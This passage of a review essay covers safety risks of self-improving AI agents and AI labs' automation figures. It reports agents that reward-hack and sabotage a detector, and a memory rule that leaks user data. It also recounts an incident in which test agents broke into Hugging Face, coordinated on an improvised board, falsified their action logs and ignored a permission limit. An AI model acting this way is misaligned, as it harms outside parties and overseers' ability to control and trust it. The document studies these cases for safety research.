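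For the last route, a program called AFlow searched for the arrangement of steps that solved the largest number of short programming problems. It started with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and, after 20 rounds, arrived at an arrangement that made three independent attempts and then chose among them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

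Nothing in the new workflow concerns safety, and the model is the same. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step preferred the most complete solution, which for a malicious request is also the most harmful one. A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the last step selects a refusal only when all three attempts refuse, the final refusal rate is

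0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the match may be partly luck. But the calculation shows that the system as a whole can become less safe even if no individual attempt does. Other methods that sample several answers and keep the most complete one could have the same weakness.

### Agents with and without lasting changes

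Newer models show a similar pattern in a benchmark of office and household assistance. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first worked on ordinary tasks and could change its standing instructions, its memory or its tools, but only one of the three. The researchers then switched off further changes and ran safety tests on both that agent and a paired agent that had never changed. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

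The changed agents completed 47.2% of the final tests, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged ones. They also failed the safety criteria in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), while the unchanged agents failed in none. This difference is largely due to how Das and colleagues built the tests. They first kept tests that an unchanged agent passed, then rewrote them up to five times to find versions that the changed agent failed and the unchanged one still passed. The 43.9% therefore measures how often this search succeeded, not the risk in normal use.

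A fairer comparison covers all the versions the search produced, including those it discarded. Over 3,435 attempts each, the changed agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and the unchanged agents 833 times (24.3%). In 514 cases only the changed agent failed, and in 242 only the unchanged one did. The search still favoured tests likely to show a difference between the two, and many attempts were rewordings of the same request. The tiny reported p-values therefore overstate the certainty, but a moderate increase in failures is still the best interpretation.

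The failures usually came from a rule that was useful for one task but too broad for others. After some administrative work, one agent instructed itself to include full insurance numbers in every administrative document. It later put those numbers and the user's bank details in a message to a friend about being late for dinner. The test request had asked for these details, so the agent failed by complying with an unwise request, which the unchanged agent had not done. Lasting changes to tools led to failures most often, in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory.

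Das and colleagues can attribute the difference to the changes as a whole but not to a particular rule. They would need to compare two agents that differed in only one note or tool to do that.

The 242 cases in which only the unchanged agent failed show that a lasting change can also make an agent safer. AIDE² is the best example so far, since its research agent became less prone to reward hacking without being selected for this. But faking results and complying with harmful requests are separate problems, and an agent might well improve on one while getting worse on the other.

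*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes safety as eroding along every route to self-improvement that researchers have examined. The survey repeats the SEAgent figures given above, so it adds no independent evidence on that system. It also points out that all the reports except SEAgent's concern text and code, which leaves agents that work with images, sound or robots largely untested.

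### How far to trust the judges

Language models graded most of these tests. Chen, Zhu and Zheng list three known biases of such judges, which can favour an answer because of its position, its length or its resemblance to their own writing. A constant bias largely cancels out when the same judge grades an agent before and after a change, unless the change alters the property that misleads the judge, for example by making answers longer.

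In Zhou's experiment, described earlier, a model learned to satisfy the judge that trained it. That danger is mostly absent from the tests by Shao and colleagues, because the loops they tested had selected changes for task performance, without using scores from the safety judges.

Human checks are also reassuring, though limited. Shao and colleagues had both a person and Gemini-2.5-Pro evaluate the 40 service cases. The human check matters because Gemini-2.5-Pro was also one of the models under test. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade agents that included GPT-4o, and report that its verdicts correlated strongly with people's. SEABench's judge, Kimi K2.5, disagreed with human annotators on two of 70 safety verdicts.

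SEABench used the judge's verdicts to choose its tasks, so an error rate of 3% matters here, though it would be harmless in most tests. A search for cases in which one agent passes and the other fails will also find cases in which the judge was wrong about one of them. This is another reason to rely on the comparison across all 3,435 attempts.

### From reward hacking to wider misconduct

The tests described so far measure the side effects of training or memory that worked as intended. A second danger arises when the self-improvement loop rewards cheating. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on this danger, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They continued pretraining a model on text that included descriptions of ways to cheat in coding tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming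 tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew a model could pass by cheating.

The model learned to cheat, for example by making the test program report success when the code did not work. At the same point in training, it began doing worse on tests for other kinds of misconduct, which the training had not rewarded. It wrote reasoning about hiding its goals and cooperated with fictional criminals. When the researchers had it work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the program in 12% of attempts.

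One possible explanation is that, in the text models learn from, people who cheat in one way often break other rules too. Training that makes cheating more probable may therefore make other misconduct more probable. If so, the damage depends partly on what cheating means in context. The researchers tested this with one of their remedies, which they call inoculation prompting. They added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

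Two other remedies also worked: preventing the model from cheating and making safety training more varied. Standard safety training on chat conversations worked only partly. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misbehavior.

The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and selected tasks that allowed it, so the experiment shows a mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is. The mechanism matters for self-training because a loop that writes its own tests may well write some that are easy to cheat on, and each round trains the model further on whatever passes. Absolute Zero limits this by running programs to check the answers. An agent that edits only its harness avoids this mechanism because its weights stay fixed, but it could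 still save a method of cheating as a skill.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering what a model writes before training on it does not always contain such a fault. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every response that contained anything but numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

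Teachers also passed on harmful traits. When the teacher had become broadly misaligned through training on insecure code, the student gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with sinister associations. Students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time. The effect also appeared with program code and written solutions to mathematics problems.

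The effect generally requires the teacher and student to share the same base model. Numbers written by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not reliably affect a student from the Qwen family. A short calculation shows why a common starting point matters. Let W be the weights of the base model and W + δ those of the teacher, where δ is the small change that carries the trait. For any given input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. Suppose the student starts at W and takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. The step is

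s = η JᵀJδ

To see whether s points in the same direction as δ, multiply the two:

δᵀs = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and normally moves it towards that change. The input can be anything, including a list of numbers. If the student had started from different weights, the same outputs would correspond to some other change, and the argument would fail. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single small step. Only the experiments show that the effect persists through full fine-tuning.

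Self-training often meets the condition for subliminal learning, because the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it come from the same original model. The risk is greatest in loops that, like STaR, return to the original model in each round and train it on examples written by the latest version. A trait that appeared in one round could then survive into the next, even if a filter kept only correct solutions. If a model instead continues training on its own latest output, teacher and student are identical, so δ is zero and no trait is passed on. Subliminal learning can therefore preserve or spread an existing fault but does not create a new one.

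Cloud and colleagues used separate teacher and student models, so it is unknown how much a trait would persist in a working self-training loop. They found that showing a model the numbers in its prompt did not pass on the trait, which suggests that an agent's written memory does not transmit traits this way.

### Which remedies worked

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each route. For weights, they added a short round of safety training after self-training. For memory, they told the agent to treat past experience as a reference and decide independently. They also told agents to assess outside projects before packaging them, and added an instruction to the final step of the workflow to consider safety when choosing a solution.

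| Measure | Before the change | After | With the remedy | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: safe responses, Absolute Zero with Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory: refusals of malicious code, SE-Agent | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory: decisions against the user's or business's interests, service cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Outside tools: refusals, Qwen3-235B | – | 7.3% | 69.0% | – |
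| Workflow: refusals of malicious code, AFlow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

Every remedy tested helped, but none fully restored the original level of safety. Where a comparison is possible, adding a sentence to the prompt recovered about a quarter of the loss. Safety training recovered a larger share, but the loss there was small, and the gain was 13 requests out of 400. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers propose, but did not test, an automatic scan for flaws and a second check before each new use.

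Das and colleagues tried monitoring instead. They found that, in Kimi K2.5's written reasoning, changed agents failed to resolve 46.6% of the risks that arose, compared with 27.8% for unchanged agents. They trained a monitor to look for unresolved risks, with GPT 5.6 Sol making the final decision. On 192 test cases, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures due to instructions or memory but only 55% of those due to tools, because the reasoning can be sound when the fault is inside the tool. The monitor also needs access to the model's full reasoning, which some companies hide.

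Developers can also test each change before it takes effect. Shao and colleagues recommend using a set of safety tests for this, keeping a record of every change, and having a way to return to an earlier version. If a self-improvement loop uses these tests to decide which changes to accept, they become part of its development score, so the developer would need different tests, and preferably a different judge, for the audit.

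Stricter rules for accepting updates can also block useful ones. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that safeguards halved the share of harmful changes an agent kept, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of available improvements it missed from zero to 16.5%. "Harmful" here means damaging to the agent's abilities, not dangerous, but a safety gate would involve the same trade-off. The decision is hardest after a task's rules change, when rejecting an update leaves an obsolete rule in place and accepting it may damage something that still works.

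All of these remedies depend on something outside the loop, such as a developer's prompt, a separate model or a fixed set of tests. FailBank, a loop designed for safety, also takes its proposals from a teacher fixed in advance. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* says it is still an open question whether an agent can stay safe while it supplies all of its own goals, feedback and updates.

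## Measurements from companies and AI laboratories that use these loops

Organisations that use these loops can measure things that most experiments leave out, such as customer satisfaction, running costs and how much checking people still do. But they seldom hold other factors such as staff, software and models constant, and they often sell or train the system they are measuring.

### A customer-service agent after five rounds

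CARE, the food-delivery agent whose every release needs a person's approval, is unusually well documented. It operates in seven regions, where it looks up orders, pays refunds and transfers customers to human staff. Jiang and colleagues wanted to replace GPT-5.4, the commercial model that had been answering customers, with a 31-billion-weight model that the company runs itself.

The loop is allowed to change only the model's weights. An outside model inspects the trained model's failures, and if it traces one to a broken tool, an ambiguous business rule or a mistaken judge, that case produces no training data. Otherwise the trained model might learn to work around the broken tool. Managers revise the business rules as needed, and the trained model receives the current rules in its prompt.

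For the model's own mistakes, training focuses on the first wrong decision in a conversation. Suppose the order system returned only "not picked up", and the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food. The correction removes the unsupported claim, but it must not add what staff found out later, because the agent could not have known it at the time. A frozen copy of the model then receives the diagnosis and the correction, and training moves the model's probabilities towards those of that copy. The fifth round used only 280 corrections.

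Each version ran on the same 559 simulated cases, separate from the failures used for training. To pass a case, the agent has to take the required steps, avoid forbidden ones and produce the right result in a simulated order system, so telling the customer that a refund is on its way is not enough. The combined score is the average of the pass rate and the share of transcripts in which the inspection confirmed no fault. In live use, the company divided customers between CARE and GPT-5.4 and compared the share of four- and five-star ratings for each.

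| Version | Cases passed | Transcripts with a confirmed fault | Combined score | Live satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.80% | 4.60% | 96.10 | – |
| Before the loop | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| Round 1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| Round 2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| Round 3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| Round 4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
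| Round 5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

Neither of the last two differences in satisfaction is statistically significant, so the company's model matched GPT-5.4 but did not demonstrably beat it. Fully replacing GPT-5.4 cuts the cost of serving an order by 70.5%, although this figure excludes spending on research and additional staff. The median reply also arrives 27.7% sooner.

Training alone may not explain the trend over the five rounds, because engineers repaired the harness between versions. They applied each repair to both models at once, so the live comparison with GPT-5.4 is the more reliable evidence. In the first round, the combined score rose by about a point while the live gap widened from 4.57 to 8.02 points. Ratings were sparse then, so the wider gap may be noise, but if the decline was real, it did not show up in the simulated cases.

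The fifth-round score is also a development score, because Jiang and colleagues tried four variants of the training method on the same 559 cases and released the one with the highest combined score. Two of the others scored below the version already in service. The released variant had 11 confirmed faults and the others had 10, 14 and 16, so the exact ranking could easily have been different.

Another training method taught the model to prefer each corrected reply to the faulty one, and its results show why the company needed both halves of the score. The model's fault rate was only 1.88%, the second lowest of all the variants, because it handed customers to human staff in the first turn and so made few decisions that could be wrong. For the same reason, it passed just 15.1% of the cases.

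These results measure only the product's performance, because nobody tested whether the fifth version would have been better than the first at producing its own successor.

### Twice as many code changes and fewer human checks

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

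Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. By April 2026, AI had multiplied output by an estimated 1.46, which they treat as their main result.

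Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The simplest model gives an average gain of 42% over the months after adoption. Two methods that compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also call their estimates an upper bound for the industry, because this company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. In code projects begun before 2022, the gain was only 12% and not statistically significant.

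Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Monthly spending on the coding tool Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because the number of developers also increased. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

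| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests without any human review increased about ninefold between early 2025 and April 2026. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and 32% of them, or about 99, had no human review. Those with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Each person could examine only about as much code as before, and the remaining pull requests received a silent approval, an automated review or both.

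This limits how well human approval works in practice as the checking step of a loop. Even when a rule requires a person to approve every change, the approval can become a formality. The company could not detect this from its target, because a merged pull request counts the same whether or not anyone examined it carefully.

Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed about level, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Neither measure detects slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to change. The measures also cannot show whether the automated reviewers miss the same errors as the models that wrote the code. If the reviewers do, automated review adds less than its 84% coverage suggests.

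Human attention was still a bottleneck for the changes people did review. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, even when He and colleagues compared changes of the same size by the same author in the same month.

Public projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI received a human review, and the typical rate for those with traces was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. This group was therefore already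 receiving less review before agents were in use.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved contributions from people with little ownership faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Code written without AI showed the opposite pattern.

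### How AI laboratories count automation

AI companies use the same tools to build their next models, so better coding tools could help produce better models, which could in turn improve the tools. The companies' published figures measure quite different things.

Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) gives the share of the company's merged code that its model Claude wrote. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

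| Figure | What it measures | Who rates it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Share of Anthropic's merged code | Anthropic | Low single digits before February 2025; over 80% in May 2026 |
| R&D Automation Index | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision | Anthropic, using its own models | Under 1% in February 2026; 26% in August |
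| Automated research intern | Ability to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | OpenAI | Reached in September 2026 |

The share of code that Claude writes does not show how much development has sped up. If Claude writes 80% of the code, total output could be five times what it was, if people still write as much as before, or unchanged, if they write only a fifth as much. Anthropic also reported that lines merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, so output clearly rose. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a good solution may need fewer of them.

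The R&D Automation Index comes closer to what matters, because leading a piece of work involves more than writing its code. Its weakness is that a Claude model rates how much Claude contributed, and the rater could share the biases of the model it is judging, as the judges in the self-training experiments did. If the rating model changed between February and August, some of the rise could also come from a different standard. Outside researchers could rate a sample of the same projects to show how large these errors are.

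A change in the mix of work could also change the index. Suppose people lead 100 projects, and agents become cheap enough to lead 35 small ones that nobody would have attempted before. If every project counts equally, agents lead 35 of 135, or 26%, although people still lead everything they led before. Weighting projects by importance would avoid this problem, but someone would also have to judge how important each project is.

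OpenAI's milestone is a threshold, not a percentage, and the company itself defined it and judged that its system had met it. The definition leaves the choice of research priorities to people. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. An agent that often needs help can still be useful, but the time people spend supervising it reduces the benefit.

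OpenAI also advertised in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. This claim is harder to assess. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card, the technical report published with the models, does not mention this contribution.

### Why faster coding need not double the pace

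In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic asked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, and found no such doubling. This test is stricter than Anthropic's automation figures, since Claude can write most of the code without doubling the pace of progress.

Suppose a research project takes ten days: four to write code, three to wait for experiments and three to choose ideas and interpret results. An agent that makes coding four times as fast reduces the four days to one. The project then takes seven days instead of ten, so the pace rises by a factor of 10/7, or about 1.43. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

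1 / (1 − f + f/k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part is 4 times as fast | 8 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.82 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 3.33 | 5.00 |

If coding takes 40% of the time, even instant coding cannot double the overall pace of work. An agent that speeds up tasks fourfold has to do so for two-thirds of all the work to double the overall pace. Raising the agent's speed-up from fourfold to eightfold helps much less than extending it to the tasks that people still do.

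The formula assumes that the remaining work stays the same. If somebody needs an extra day to check the agent's code, the project takes eight days and the gain falls from 1.43 to 1.25. But faster coding can also let researchers test ideas they would otherwise have skipped, which could raise the gain above the formula's estimate.

Limited computing power can also hold back the whole process, because writing the code for an experiment sooner does not necessarily make the experiment finish sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models.

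People's estimates of their own productivity vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated a gain of about four times. Cunningham and colleagues think the upward trend is clear but the size of the gains is hard to interpret. A researcher who feels four times as productive may be thinking mainly of the tasks where the agent helps most.

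### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

An improvement in AI can speed up research even if the resulting loop eventually runs out of momentum. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps getting faster without more researchers, more computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

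r · e · c > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

The factor c describes how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate c at 6.5. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency therefore raises the index by about 0.065 points.

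The last factor, e, is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more point of capability. With the other two values fixed, e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that e has been around 9% since coding agents appeared.

A 1% outside improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points of capability. At 9% per point, this increases research effort by about 0.59%. With r = 1, that eventually improves algorithms by another 0.59%. Later cycles add 0.34%, 0.20% and so on, and the total improvement, including the initial 1%, approaches 2.4%. The feedback more than doubles the effect of an outside improvement, but it cannot sustain progress indefinitely without further outside improvements. At 15.4% per point, each cycle would improve algorithms by another 1%.

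The conclusion depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold annual growth for the whole process of building a model. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7.3%, below their estimate of 9%. If efficiency instead tripled while research effort quadrupled, the threshold would rise to about 19%.

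Research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how large that share was initially, so the effect on r is unclear. The calculation also assumes that the 9% is constant, although Cunningham and colleagues see signs that it has been rising. They roughly estimate that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but they do not rule out that it soon could be.

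The model also allows for short-lived acceleration. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes and AI improves only one of them. If their computing costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies A₁ and A₂ of the two processes:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both processes start with an efficiency of 1, A is 0.5. Making the second process ten times as efficient raises A to 0.91, and even infinite efficiency would raise it only to 1. Progress looks rapid while the second process uses most of the resources, then stalls until somebody improves the first. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as in making a program run faster, and less in choosing a new model architecture.

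Better data could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. An experiment that randomly assigned research teams to more or less capable models would measure e more directly than surveys can.

### Agents with an open research question

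Kirgis and colleagues tested a part of research that automation indexes and coding benchmarks largely do not measure. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were not public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar kinds of input. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

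Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, additional computing power for experiments and access to the web. Without human help, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical problem that people had to fix was a bug in the harness, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected technical errors that the agents could not resolve.

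The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The researchers found the agents' initial hypotheses sensible and similar to their own, but the agents then rejected those hypotheses after small tests on examples the agents had chosen or invented. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their money for model calls.

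The most relevant failure for a plan-do-check-act loop was in how the agents responded to reviews. The harness provided AI reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. When an outside AI reviewer was more lenient than the others, the agents gave its favourable opinion too much weight.

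The reviewer's rejection of both papers doesn't establish that it was a good verifier, because both deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. The overlap in specific criticisms is better evidence, but the reviewer listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones without making clear which mattered most. A good test would include papers that experts had accepted.

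Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the code or the records of model calls. The agents began with ambitious claims and withdrew them when the results did not support them, though often on too little evidence.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures are unlikely to be specific to one system. They planned further tests with newer models, which may do better.

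The result also does not contradict OpenAI's claim about its research intern, because OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks under human direction, while the agents in this experiment had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question. It is unclear how much AI progress depends on such open questions. If most of it comes from improving scores that a program can compute, agents could speed it up considerably without becoming good independent researchers.

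### Loops that work on safety

The same methods can be used for safety research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on automated alignment researchers, agents that study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Kirgis and colleagues' survey of automated research includes a related system, the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher (Wen and colleagues, 2026). Its agents work in parallel on how to train a stronger model with supervision from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

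A program scores each training method the agents propose by how well the resulting model performs. Wen and colleagues reported that the agents got better results than human researchers in a limited comparison. Safety research can therefore benefit from the same quick feedback that has helped agents with coding.

But the researchers can compute the score only because they already know the right answers to the test questions. In the situation the experiment is meant to represent, people would not know them. The loop cannot measure whether a method that an agent selects for its high score on known answers would also work where nobody can check the answers.

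## Incident reports and what developers changed afterwards

An incident report can establish that an agent did something, and under which instructions and safeguards. It is a poor guide to how often agents do such things, because developers can report only what they notice and seldom count the similar runs in which nothing went wrong. But it has an advantage over an experiment because the agent encountered real faults and opportunities, including some that nobody had thought to test.

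Most of the incidents developers reported in 2026 involved agents that persisted at a task, not agents that changed themselves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a mild example from limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways OpenAI's tests had not covered. Such failures can occur even when a model keeps nothing from one task to the next. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.

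### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated separately and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

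The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI meant for the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

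Many of the tasks may have no solution. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

The agents held the discussion on a message board they improvised inside a shared internal service. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

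Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the automatic scorer. The agents had already worked out the flags without solving their tasks. But some had found the benchmark's public description, and in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check whether an agent had used the intended weakness. They searched Hugging Face for clues to how that check worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they had, and the attack did not raise their scores.

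OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions online, though it also describes their reasoning about the scorer. Under either explanation, this was reward hacking on a much larger scale than deleting a failing test.

Many agents wrote that the attack lay outside their task and joined anyway. One agent stopped because it had no permission to act on another company's systems, then continued when a second agent posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part, and some objected to particular tactics. The agents also experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries. The investigators found only small tests of this, but a successful large falsification would have been harder to find.

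### One event or 700

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so it is tempting to divide 700 by that number and call the result a rate. But the agents influenced one another. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board when stuck. Among 20,000 agents working independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

Once the board exists, the outcome depends on how readily other agents join it. That tendency is different from the tendency to create a board, and was evidently much stronger. The 700 participants are therefore closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones.

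In a test OpenAI built after the incident, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. This suggests that customers face a much lower risk, but it doesn't measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

The July attack was not the only incident. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations by late October about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Nobody has published the number of runs, so these counts can't be converted into rates.

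### Whether the agents improved themselves

The models' weights stayed fixed during the attack, and the agents were trying to pass their current tasks. But the message board worked like a long-term memory, because agents that arrived late could start from what earlier agents had discovered. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, it cleared an earlier board without recognising its importance, and the agents soon set up another.

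OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The training reinforced the cheating, and this lasting change may have made similar conduct more likely in the later test. This fits the reward-hacking experiments described earlier, in which rewarded cheating led to other misconduct.

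The evidence is weaker than in those experiments because OpenAI had not trained a second copy of the model without the cheating for comparison. OpenAI suggests that the communication began as a side effect of training other agents to work in teams. Neither explanation has independent support, since the METR and Redwood investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

### How far to trust the investigation

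The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an inquiry should establish, including the conditions of the incident, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, which training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies address the cause. The July investigation covered the conditions and the agents' reasoning, but not the other three items.

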